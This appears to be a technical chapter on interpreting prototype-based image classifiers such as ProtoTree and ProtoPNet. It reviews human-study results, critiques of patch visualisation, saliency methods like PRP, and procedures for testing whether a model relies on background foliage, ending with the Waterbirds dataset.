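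In one excerpt from a tree of height 9, Nauta and colleagues describe the top node as "a bit challenging" to interpret. Lower down, however, they could point to a red-brown spot that the Green Kingfisher, Hooded Merganser and Red-breasted Merganser share.

A background cue near the top would also do more damage, since every photograph passes through the top node and about half pass through each of the two nodes directly below it. For nodes near the top, the lists of species on each side may be more informative than the patch. If gulls and terns go one way and warblers the other, the node may be responding to sky or water, or to white plumage. The reader should probably mark such a node as unclear and test it first.

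Prototypes further down can be ambiguous too. Nauta and colleagues could not tell whether the sixth prototype on the path of a Tree Swallow matched the bird's white chest or a curved branch in the background. They suggest showing a cluster of patches for each prototype, or indicating whether color or shape mattered most to the match.

### How well people read prototype models

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first studies of how people read ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 participants through Mechanical Turk for 19 studies, with 50 people in each, and also tested two methods that explain predictions with heat maps. The prototype studies used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

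In the "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the "distinction" task, they tried to pick the correct prediction out of four. In pilot studies, a full ProtoTree overwhelmed people, so for the distinction task Kim and colleagues showed the model's decisions up to the last two nodes. Participants then decided whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present, which led them to one of four species.

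| Result | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 66.0% | 73.2% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 62.8% | 53.6% | 50% |
| Correct choice out of four | 33.8% | 54.5% | 25% |

Participants believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones. When choosing among four species, they succeeded 33.8% of the time, only slightly better than the 25% expected by chance. If they judged the two prototypes independently and equally well, that rate means they agreed with the model on about 58% of individual judgments, compared with 50% for random guessing.

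The tree structure does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree. They had more trouble with the matches. Their ratings of how similar a prototype and its matched region looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Asking participants to name the first step they disagreed with did not help, as they scored 52.8% in that version of the agreement task, which was not significantly better than guessing. When a person reads the path of a wrong prediction, the step that looks wrong to them may therefore not be the one that caused the error.

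Davoodi and colleagues criticize this work, arguing that people interpret fine-grained rating scales differently, that the rectangular patches can mislead, and that a study of two prototype models on one dataset is small. In their own study, they compared six prototype models on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the region of strongest response instead of drawing a rectangle, and required workers to pass a qualification test.

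Their results point to the same weakness. Workers found 89.56% of ProtoTree's prototypes acceptable, but judged a prototype and its matched region conceptually similar only 34.97% of the time. No model scored above 43% on similarity. Someone who looked only at the displayed patches would therefore probably overestimate how well they understood the model, so the reading procedure needs matches from other photographs.

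Workers were instructed that a good patch contains only relevant parts of the subject, so they should have rated a patch of foliage as bad. They rejected about one in ten ProtoTree patches, which would mean about 20 patches to investigate in a tree with 200 prototypes. This estimate is rough because the rejection rate combines all three datasets and includes patches rejected for other reasons.

People seem to follow the matches of some newer models better, though they still make many mistakes. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 participants prototypes from three models and asked which of four regions in a new image matched each one. Participants chose correctly 60% of the time for PIP-Net and 69% for DisParQ, a new model that assigns each position in an image to exactly one concept. Guessing would give 25%. The task differs from those in HIVE, so these scores are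 not directly comparable with ProtoTree's 33.8%.

Pardyl and colleagues caution that even visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations. For example, a prototype that matched foliage every time would be very easy to interpret but could still reflect a bias in the dataset.

None of these studies asked participants to search for background cues. That task may be easier in one respect, because recognizing a leaf takes less skill than judging whether a patch of feathers is evidence of a particular species. Most participants were not specialists, and Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers rarely test prototype models with domain experts because of the cost and effort.

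In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype model with ten clinicians, who estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with its explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates. It fell to 14.3 with the explanations, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse. Their average confidence still rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Someone who finds a leaf in a bird classifier's prototypes could become overconfident in the same way, so it is worth having a second person mark the prototypes without seeing the first person's notes.

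## Checking what a displayed patch stands for

Because of how ProtoTree positions the rectangle around a patch, it may mark a part of the photograph that had little effect on the match score, so two people can agree that the patch shows a leaf and still misunderstand the prototype.

### From a 7 by 7 grid to a rectangle

To display a prototype, Nauta and colleagues rerun the network on the training photograph the prototype came from and compute how similar each of the 49 latent patches is to the prototype. The scores form a 7 by 7 grid, with a 1 at the prototype's original position. They enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new value from the 16 nearest scores, and show the part of the photograph around the highest value.

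Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoTree sets the other 48 scores to zero, keeping only the best match, before enlarging the grid. Enlarging a single score always produces a smooth bump of the same shape, except near the edges, so the rectangle depends only on the grid position of the best match. At 32 pixels per position, a best match in the fifth column and second row always gives a rectangle centered about 144 pixels from the left and 48 from the top, whichever pixels produced the match.

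ProtoPNet keeps all 49 scores and draws its rectangle around the highest 5% of the enlarged values. The smooth transitions in its heat maps suggest fine detail, but *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that they probably come from the enlargement.

Neither calculation accounts for the network's filters. Two networks get the same rectangle if the same grid position scores highest, even if one network's latent patches depend on regions 60 pixels wide and the other's on regions 400 pixels wide. ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field, but Xu-Darme and colleagues found that it never uses the result.

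Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that swapping the rows and columns of the grid would break its link with the photograph. ProtoTree's predictions would stay exactly the same, because it uses the nearest latent patch wherever it is, but the rectangle in the example would move to the second column and fifth row. The display is therefore correct only if the information at each grid position comes mainly from the corresponding area of the photograph, and ProtoTree's training error does not require this.

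Carmichael and colleagues also calculated receptive fields for the networks used in earlier prototype models. In most of these networks, a latent patch could depend on every pixel in the photograph. In the network with the lowest average, a patch could depend on about 70% of the pixels on average. These figures are upper limits, so they do not prove that the rectangles are wrong.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the rectangle influence the match. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew the usual rectangle. They then altered only the pixels outside it, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the match score. The score would not change if the rectangle contained everything that mattered, but in one of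 their illustrations it fell by 75%. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two other prototype models, TesNet and ProtoPool. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures and TesNet the least. However, the alterations were designed to lower the score as much as possible, so ordinary leaves or water outside the rectangle might matter much less.

### Tracing a match score back to pixels

Another way to choose the patch is to apply a saliency method to the match score at the winning grid position.

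SmoothGrads uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradients can vary erratically between neighboring pixels, so the method adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their gradients. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied each pixel's average gradient by its value.

*Prototypical Relevance Propagation*, or PRP, divides the match score among the pixels by working backward through the network. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed it for ProtoPNet from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The winning grid position starts with the whole match score as its "relevance". PRP first splits this among the numbers in the latent patch. If $d_c$ is the squared difference between the latent patch and the prototype in number $c$, that number's share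 is

$$\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k \gamma_k}, \qquad \gamma_c = \frac{1}{d_c + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Numbers that match closely get most of the relevance. One odd consequence is that a feature missing from both the photograph and the prototype also counts as a close match.

PRP then passes the relevance back one layer at a time. In the basic rule, unit $i$ in one layer receives from unit $j$ in the next layer

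$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to its value and $z_j$ is the total of all contributions. If unit $j$ has a relevance of 2 and unit $i$ supplied three quarters of its value, unit $i$ receives 1.5. For most layers, Gautam and colleagues use a variant that counts only positive contributions. At the end, each pixel has a share of the original match score. Unlike upsampling, PRP can highlight several separate areas, such as a leaf and a wing, for the same prototype.

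### A watermark and a yellow square

Gautam and colleagues tested PRP on cues they knew were in the data. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labeled photographs, about 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. They trained a ProtoPNet on this collection and found a horse prototype whose upsampled heat map covered the lower left corner of a picture. That corner contained both grass and a watermark, so a person could not tell from the heat map which one mattered. The PRP map put most of the relevance on the watermark's text. Other horse prototypes responded to the face, the legs or the presence of a rider.

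For a more controlled test, the researchers added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to photographs of stop signs. They trained ProtoPNets on four versions of a traffic-sign dataset with five classes, using ten prototypes per class. The square was on all the stop signs in the first version, half in the second and a fifth in the third. In the fourth, 15% of the stop signs had the square and were mislabeled "speed limit", as if someone had sabotaged the data.

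For the three versions in the table below, the researchers used the upsampled heat maps to identify the prototypes that seemed to show the square. They removed these prototypes and retrained the last layer, which sets the weights of the remaining ones. If the heat maps had identified every prototype that carried the cue, removing them should have eliminated the cue's effect. The table gives the accuracy on stop signs.

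| Training data | Test photographs | Original model | Suspected prototypes removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | Without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Square on half of them | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Square on 15%, labeled "speed limit" | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
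| | Without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

The first model relied on the square, since it recognized only 6.5% of stop signs without one. None of the heat maps for its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, although two seemed to touch it. After the researchers removed those two prototypes and retrained the last layer, the model still recognized 88.8% of stop signs with the square but only 38.2% of those without it. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore have responded to the square too. This conclusion follows from the accuracies alone, so it does not depend on PRP.

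In the sabotaged model, the heat maps linked only one speed-limit prototype to the square, but removing that prototype barely helped. PRP showed that nearly all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square. In the model with the square on half of the stop signs, PRP placed relevance on the square for all ten stop-sign prototypes, though less for three of them. Two of those three later turned out to respond strongly even to random noise, so a PRP map can look meaningful even when the prototype has learned nothing useful.

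Gautam and colleagues also used the PRP maps to sort the training photographs automatically into two groups. One of the methods they tried separated stop signs with the square from those without it with 99.57% accuracy when half of the signs had the square, and 94.54% when a fifth did. This could help someone who suspects that a model relies on a cue but has no labels showing which photographs contain it.

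These experiments show that upsampling can hide a learned bias. A ProtoTree has fewer prototypes to spread a cue across, but it also displays them by upsampling, so some might respond to foliage even though their patches show feathers.

### How often ProtoTree's patches miss the bird

*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), the shorter version of their critique, compared upsampling with PRP and SmoothGrads for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, using randomly generated maps as a baseline.

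In their deletion test, they colored the pixels that a method ranked highest black and measured how much of the match score remained. If $S(x)$ is the original score for a photograph $x$, and $x_a$ is the same photograph with the top $a$% of pixels blackened, the remaining fraction is

$$\tau(a) = \frac{s(x_a)}{S(x)},$$

where $s$ is the score at the original grid position. They raised $a$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and averaged the fractions. A low average means that the method found pixels the score depended on. An average near 1 means that the blackened pixels hardly mattered. Two percent of a photograph is about 1,000 pixels, or roughly the area of one grid position.

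Their overlap test used the outlines of the birds. They called a patch irrelevant if less than 5% of it lay on the bird. The researchers applied both tests to the training photographs that supplied the prototypes and to test photographs in which the tree had found a prototype. These are the results for ProtoTree on the bird photographs:

| Measure | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
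| Deletion score, prototypes | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deletion score, test photographs | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Irrelevant patches, prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% | 8.7% | not reported |
| Irrelevant patches, test photographs | 51.9% | 0.5% | 14.5% | not reported |

Blackening the area that ProtoTree displays for a prototype lowered the score by only 2% on average, hardly more than blackening random pixels. Results were similar on a dataset of cars, where the score fell to 0.96 of its original value with upsampling, 0.75 with PRP and 0.99 with random maps.

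In a tree of 200 prototypes, the overlap results would mean that about 71 prototypes show background with upsampling, 17 with SmoothGrads and one with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that upsampling creates a false sense of bias. In their example, the displayed patches suggest that the model is comparing tree branches, but the other methods show that the bird also contributes to the match.

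ProtoPNet's display did much better. With the same type of network, its deletion score for prototypes was 0.39 with upsampling and 0.31 with PRP, and only 2.1% of its upsampled prototype patches were irrelevant. Xu-Darme and colleagues give two likely reasons. They cropped ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird, which left less background for a misplaced rectangle to cover, and ProtoTree's prototypes seem to depend on larger areas. When the researchers kept blackening pixels in the order given by PRP, the score for a ProtoPNet prototype fell below a fifth of its original value before they had blackened 2% of the photograph. For a ProtoTree prototype, they had to blacken about 7%.

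A patch that shows the top 2% of pixels covers less than a third of the 7% that matters to a typical ProtoTree prototype, even if PRP has ranked the pixels correctly. Seven percent of the photograph is about 3,500 pixels, the area of a square 59 pixels wide, and could easily include both a leaf and part of the bird.

### How far the critique goes

The deletion test is good evidence that ProtoTree's displayed patches are often in the wrong place. The overlap test is much weaker evidence that the model ignores the background, because its 5% criterion would count a patch as relevant even if 94% of its area were on leaves and only 6% on a wing.

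Scattered pixels pass this test especially easily. If the bird fills a fifth of a photograph, about a fifth of randomly chosen pixels will lie on it, well above 5%. A random map could have a very low rate of irrelevant patches, and without that baseline it is hard to know how much of PRP's 0.5% reflects accurate location. PRP did much better than random maps in the deletion test, so its maps contain some information about the match. Still, the average share of relevance on the bird, compared with the bird's share of the photograph, would be a more useful result.

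PRP and SmoothGrads also give different results. SmoothGrads found 17 times as many irrelevant patches as PRP in the prototypes, and 29 times as many in the test photographs. PRP had better deletion scores, which is a reason to trust it more, but its scores varied a lot between prototypes, with an average of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.28.

Another test gave PRP mixed results. Carmichael and colleagues started with a random image, restored the real photograph's pixels in order of importance, as ranked by each method, and measured how many it took for the match score to recover. On a shortened ResNet18, a smaller network from the same family as ProtoTree's, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels and upsampling needed 96.8%. On a shortened ResNet50, PRP needed all of them and upsampling needed 97.8%. The test used a different prototype model, so these results do not overturn those for ProtoTree,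 but they show that PRP is not always better than upsampling.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also found that PRP's maps were most consistent for PIP-Net, more variable for ProtoPNet and less reliable for ProtoPool. The paper links these differences to how well each model separates features. Like ProtoPool, ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes, which is a reason for some caution about PRP's results on ProtoTree.

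Blackened pixels are also a problem because no bird photograph contains such black areas, and the network may react to them unpredictably. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore stopped at 2% in the main test. The high scores for random maps and upsampling suggest that blackening alone has little effect on ProtoTree, but PRP may favor pixels along sharp edges, where a black spot could have a larger effect than elsewhere. Repeating the test with blurred pixels would help settle this.

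The deletion test also keeps measuring the original grid position, whereas the decision tree always uses the best match in the photograph. If someone blackens one leaf in a bush, the tree may match another leaf instead. A large drop in the test therefore does not mean that the photograph would take a different branch.

The 35.4% may overstate the problem in the tree that Nauta and colleagues published. They took their displayed patches from cropped photographs, where a rectangle is less likely to miss the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues seem to have used whole photographs for ProtoTree, since they mention cropping only for ProtoPNet.

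### What this means for the foliage finding

Xu-Darme and colleagues reported averages for whole trees and did not examine the node that separates the catbird from the tern. Their averages still give a rough idea of how reliable a displayed patch of foliage is. If every prototype that a saliency method places on the background also has a background patch under upsampling, then about one in four of the upsampled background patches would remain on the background with SmoothGrads, and about one in 70 with PRP. On this evidence, a patch that shows foliage is a poor reason to conclude that the prototype responds only to foliage.

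But the finding could hold even if the prototype also responds to things other than foliage. If the leaf supplied half of the match score and the catbird's gray wing supplied the rest, the patch would pass the overlap test, and removing the leaf could still shift the prediction toward the tern. There is also a plausible reason why the classifier learned this cue, and there may be no such reason for many of the other background patches.

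The foliage finding is therefore unconfirmed, but the critique does not refute it. A PRP map of the leaf node would help test the finding, and an experiment that changes the foliage would help more.

### Displays in newer models

The problem also affects *vision transformers*, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. Upsampling is especially doubtful for these networks because they let every part of a photograph exchange information with every other part, so the information at one grid position may have come from anywhere. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two examples of heat maps from a ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer. In both, the strongest responses were mostly outside the object and scattered across the background.

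*Keep the Faith* (2023) replaces the display with one based on Shapley values, which measure each image part's average effect on the match score when it is added to different combinations of the other parts. In a test that removes pixels in order of importance, this display did more than 1,000 times better than ProtoPNet's. The paper suggests that the method would also work for ProtoTree, but it requires small changes to the architecture, so it may not work on a finished tree as it is.

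Another approach is to build a model whose patches are easier to locate. Carmichael and colleagues limited the receptive field and displayed exactly that area. Their model reached 75.3% accuracy on the birds when a latent patch could depend on only 9.69% of the photograph on average, and 80.1% when it could depend on 70.4%. Someone looking for background cues may reasonably accept the lower accuracy in order to know which pixels could have affected a match.

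Sacha and colleagues kept the network and changed its training. They passed each photograph through the model a second time with everything outside the displayed area masked, and penalized any difference in a prototype's scores between the two passes. They also covered random parts of the training photographs. These changes made all four models, including ProtoTree, more resistant to changes outside the displayed area. The second pass increased training time by about 40%.

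The most recent test, in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), checks whether the contribution a model assigns to each part of a bird predicts the effect of removing that part from the photograph. The paper proposes a vision transformer that keeps the parts separate. When the researchers replaced a part with the same part from another species, the contributions of all other parts changed by at most 0.044. On the datasets of similar classes, the replaced part still pointed to the original class in at most 0.5% of cases, and to the new one in 57 to 80%. A ProtoTree doesn't guarantee this separation, since changing a leaf in the photograph can alter the latent patches over the bird.

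### Green color or leaf shape

Even a correctly placed patch does not show which property of the leaf the prototype responds to. It could be the green color, the pointed outline or the pattern of veins, and each would lead to different mistakes. A prototype that responds to green might match a tern in front of a lawn, while one that responds to the outline might also match brown autumn leaves.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, developed a way to separate these possibilities. They made five altered versions of each photograph:

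- For contrast, they blended the photograph with its average gray.
- For saturation, they blended it with a black-and-white version.
- For hue, they shifted all the colors, for instance from blue toward purple.
- For shape, they warped the picture along a wave.
- For texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a noise-removal filter.

The importance of a property for one photograph is the drop in the match score at the original grid position. To get an overall value for a prototype, they average the drops over all the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that match it well:

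$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k g_k\,(g_k - \hat{g}_k)}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

Here $g_k$ is the match score of photograph $k$ and $\hat{g}_k$ is its score after the alteration. Without the weights, the many photographs that never contained the prototype would pull every average toward zero. To make the five values comparable, the researchers adjusted the strength of the alterations so that each changed the latent patches by the same amount on average.

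They applied this to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for birds. Hue, shape and texture mattered a lot for some prototypes and little for others, while contrast and saturation usually had moderate effects. Several patches were misleading. For one that showed red webbed feet, color mattered far more than shape, though a person might have expected it to match other webbed feet. Another seemed to show a red eye, but its strongest matches in other species had light and dark stripes around the eye.

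The most relevant example is a patch from a Spotted Catbird, a green bird of a different species from the Gray Catbird. The prototype responded to the spots, and the match depended on texture, contrast and shape. Hue was unimportant, although a person would probably look for something green. Matches to a green patch in a ProtoTree could likewise depend little on color.

The model can also rely on different visual features in patches that look alike. Among four similar prototypes of the White Pelican, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

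The evidence that these values are stable is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues compared the values from the training and test photographs and reported no significant difference, but their p-values were extremely small, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The alterations can also overlap, since smoothing away texture may blur an outline. And because each alteration affects the whole photograph, the method cannot show whether the important green was on the leaf or on the bird.

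The method should also work for ProtoTree, where its results are easy to interpret. Suppose a catbird photograph has a match score of 0.80 for the leaf prototype, which falls to 0.40 after a change in hue, 0.75 after warping and 0.70 after smoothing. Color would matter most to the match, and with greedy routing only the change in hue would send the photograph toward the tern. The ProtoTree paper does not report such a test for the leaf.

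### A short checking procedure

The following steps show how to get from a suspicious prototype's displayed patch to a hypothesis worth testing. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (2024) makes the second step's comparison easier because it includes upsampling, SmoothGrads, PRP and random maps.

1. Look at the whole photograph and note which grid position won. Treat the rectangle as a guess about the location.
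2. Make PRP and SmoothGrads maps for the photograph that supplied the prototype and for about ten test photographs that match it. Add random maps as a baseline.
3. Blacken the highest-ranked pixels for each map, up to about 10% of the photograph, and record how the match score falls. Repeat this with blurring. Discard a map that does no better than the random one.
4. Use the bird's outline to calculate how much of the relevance lies on the bird, and compare this with the bird's share of the photograph. Avoid a pass mark such as 5%.
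5. Change the hue, shape and texture separately, and check whether any of the changes would send the photograph down the other branch.
6. Write down what the prototype seems to respond to, including mixtures such as "green leaf and gray wing". If the maps disagree, mark it as unclear and keep it on the list for testing.

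## Testing whether the cue is in the data and changes predictions

Three predictions follow from the hypothesis that a node relies on foliage, and each can fail while the others hold. If the node learned the cue from the training photographs, foliage should be more common in them behind Gray Catbirds than behind Black Terns. If the model relies on the cue, replacing the foliage should change how the tree routes a photograph, and the tree should misclassify catbirds more often when they have no foliage behind them.

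### Counting foliage for each species

Nauta and colleagues give no counts for the catbird and the tern, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that foliage is visible in 21 of 30 catbird photographs and 2 of 30 tern photographs. Guessing "catbird" when foliage is visible and "tern" otherwise would be right for 21 catbirds and 28 terns, which is 49 of 60 photographs, or 82%. A model that has already narrowed the choice to these two species could gain a lot from this cue.

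The Matthews correlation coefficient expresses the strength of the association as one number, which is 0 if there is no association and 1 if foliage predicts the species perfectly. If $a$ and $b$ are the catbirds with and without foliage, and $c$ and $d$ are the terns with and without it,

$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{21 \times 28 - 9 \times 2}{\sqrt{30 \times 30 \times 23 \times 37}} \approx 0.65 .$$

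Counts from 30 photographs give only rough estimates. In a larger collection gathered the same way, the share with foliage could plausibly be from 52% to 83% for catbirds and from 2% to 21% for terns (95% confidence intervals). These ranges are far apart, so the association is probably real, whereas a smaller difference, such as 12 against 7, could easily be due to chance.

It helps to decide beforehand whether reeds, grass and blurred greenery count as foliage, and to have a separate category for unclear cases such as a lake with trees on the far shore. Covering the bird with a rectangle makes the species less likely to influence the person counting. Most of ProtoTree's training images were crops, so foliage at the edge of the full photograph matters less than foliage close to the bird. Sky and water also need counting, because Nauta and colleagues explain the leaf node by the terns' surroundings.

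Counting works only for cues that someone has already thought of. Training a separate classifier on photographs with their subjects removed is another way to measure how well the backgrounds predict the class. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, by blacking out the object or covering it with copies of the surrounding background. Models trained on these pictures were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A similar classifier for catbirds and terns would show whether their backgrounds differ. Blacking out a rectangle around each bird, instead of its exact outline, would remove most of the information about its shape, which the classifier could otherwise use.

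None of these measurements involves the prototype, so one can also count how often it matches photographs with and without foliage. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues ran a comparable check on a network trained to separate water birds from land birds on artificially biased backgrounds. They split the network's features into "concepts" and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient between each concept's presence and the type of background. Among statistically significant pairs, the coefficient averaged 0.39 for concepts that their method had flagged as biased and 0.15 for the others. A prototype that responds to a background cue may therefore correlate only moderately with it. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that the prototype responds to foliage, because it could be matching the plumage of the catbirds photographed in front of it.

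### Changing the background and the bird

Editing a photograph can separate the effect of the foliage from that of the plumage. The bird photographs come with outlines, which can be used to cut out a catbird and paste it onto a lake. The bird stays the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the new background or from the editing.

In the earlier invented example, a photograph passes three tests with distances of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, and the path probability is 0.58. Suppose this time that the first prototype is the one that responds to foliage, and that removing the foliage raises the first distance from 0.2 to 1.2. The probability of going right at that node falls from 0.82 to 0.30, and the path probability becomes

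$$0.30 \times 0.78 \times 0.90 \approx 0.21 .$$

The path's contribution to the catbird's total falls from 0.55 to 0.20. With greedy routing, the photograph now goes left at the first node and never reaches the other two tests. If the foliage test had come last, the path probability would have fallen by the same factor, but the photograph would have reached a neighboring end node instead of one in the other half of the tree.

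The reverse edit keeps the leaves and replaces the catbird with a tern. If the photograph still takes the right branch, the node can be matched without a catbird. The tern will not cover exactly the same area, so the editor has to fill the gaps with nearby leaves or start from a leafy scene without a bird. Together with the unedited photographs, the two edits give four combinations of bird and background. The table shows invented results for the foliage node.

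| Photograph | Distance to the prototype | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Catbird among leaves | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Catbird over water | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Tern among leaves | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Tern over water | 2.3 | 0.10 |

Changing the background lowers the probability by 0.52 for the catbird and 0.64 for the tern. Changing the bird lowers it by only 0.08 among leaves and 0.20 over water. This prototype would respond mostly to foliage and slightly to the bird. If it responded only to the bird, the two catbird photographs would be at similar distances from the prototype. If it responded to a mixture of leaf and wing, which a saliency map might not rule out, both edits would have large effects.

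The tree computes a distance at every node, including those the greedy path never reaches. All of these distances should be recorded for each version of a photograph, along with the path and the predicted species, because a new background can also affect tests that nobody suspected. The grid position of the best match is useful too. If the match moves from a leaf to the bird's wing after the edit, the prototype may respond to both.

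The predicted species is a cruder measure, since a cue can matter without being decisive. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, therefore measure the change in the score of the class that the model originally predicted,

$$\Delta = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $z_c$ is the score for class $c$, $x$ is the original photograph and $x^{\setminus q}$ is the same photograph without cue $q$. For a ProtoTree, the probability of the species can serve as the score. Wang and Lu keep only photographs in which $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold, because they want to trace cues that matter. Someone estimating how much foliage matters overall should keep the small and negative values as well, or the average will be too high.

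Replacing the latent patches over the leaves, instead of editing the photograph, can underestimate the cue's effect on the prediction. Wang and Lu tried such replacements at successive layers of several networks. In early layers, replacing the features at the cue's location undid most of its effect, but in later layers it no longer did, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. The same is likely true of ProtoTree's latent patches, which come from the end of its network.

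### Controls for unnatural edits

A pasted bird may have a hard edge, the wrong lighting or a rim of leftover leaves, and the network may react to any of these. Blackening the background is worse. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 quickly changed its predictions, even when they started with the least important squares. The new predictions were often classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the photograph was black, most predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

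ProtoTree also uses a convolutional network, and blackening everything except the bird could easily remove three quarters of the picture. Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the network on partly blackened photographs. Retraining does not help much in testing a finished ProtoTree, because it would change the prototypes. They also found that vision transformers can avoid the problem by processing only the remaining parts of the photograph, which a convolutional network cannot do.

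A better control is to replace the background with one from another image of the same class. Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class. Both versions were edited in the same way, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly reflects the information in the background. For one network pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with a background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one. The drop between the two edited versions was 6.0 percentage points. Measuring from the original photographs instead would give a drop of 19.9 points, which includes the effect of the editing. Across all their models, the difference between the two edited versions ranged from 6 to 22 points.

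For the leaf node, the control is a catbird pasted onto different foliage. Some catbird photographs contain no leaves, so not every one can supply the background. If the new foliage raises the distance in the example from 0.2 to 0.35, the path probability falls from 0.58 to 0.50, which is roughly the effect of the editing. Only the further fall to 0.21 over water supports the foliage hypothesis.

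Using several replacement backgrounds helps show whether a result depends on one of them. If the probability of going right drops when the new background is a lake but not when it is sand or a plain wall, the node may be responding to water. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a paper on object recognition, puts cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise whose coarse patterns are stronger than its fine ones, as in natural images. A result that holds for all three is less likely to come from the choice of background.

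Some edits will still fail. Wang and Lu exclude pairs in which the cue remains, the rest of the scene changes substantially, or the editing is obvious. The person excluding pairs should not know how the tree routed the photographs, because they might be tempted to reject edits that gave inconvenient results.

### Comparing accuracy by group

Edited photographs show that foliage can change a prediction, but not how often it causes mistakes in ordinary use. Measuring that requires comparing the model's accuracy on unedited photographs with and without foliage. Suppose a model correctly classifies 76 of 80 catbirds with foliage (95%) and 12 of 20 without it (60%). Its overall accuracy of 88% looks respectable, but it misclassifies 40% of the catbirds without foliage.

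This comparison is harder on the real test set, which has only about 30 photographs of each species. If 30% of the catbird photographs lacked foliage, that group would contain only nine, and each one would change the group's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Even in the invented example, 12 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 78%. The best remedy would be new catbird photographs without foliage. Pooling several species whose paths run through similar foliage prototypes would also help, though it can hide differences between the nodes.

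Sometimes a group, such as terns among leaves, has no photographs. The classifier's accuracy on that group is then unknown, and edited photographs are the only available substitute. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) evaluates models in a related situation, where the training data contain none of the unusual combinations.

Catbirds without foliage may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as being farther away, in flight or against a bright sky. A partial check is to compare only photographs in which the bird has a similar size and pose. If the decision paths also show that most of the eight failures in the example went left at the foliage node, the cue is a good explanation.

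### Waterbirds, a dataset with a planted background cue

The standard test for this kind of bias uses the same bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by sorting the 200 species into two classes. Seabirds and waterfowl, including gulls, terns, pelicans and mallards, became "waterbirds", and the rest became "landbirds", so the Black Tern is a waterbird and the Gray Catbird is a landbird.

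They used the outlines to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of scenery photographs. Water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on water and half on land, so there are enough images of the unusual combinations to measure performance on them.

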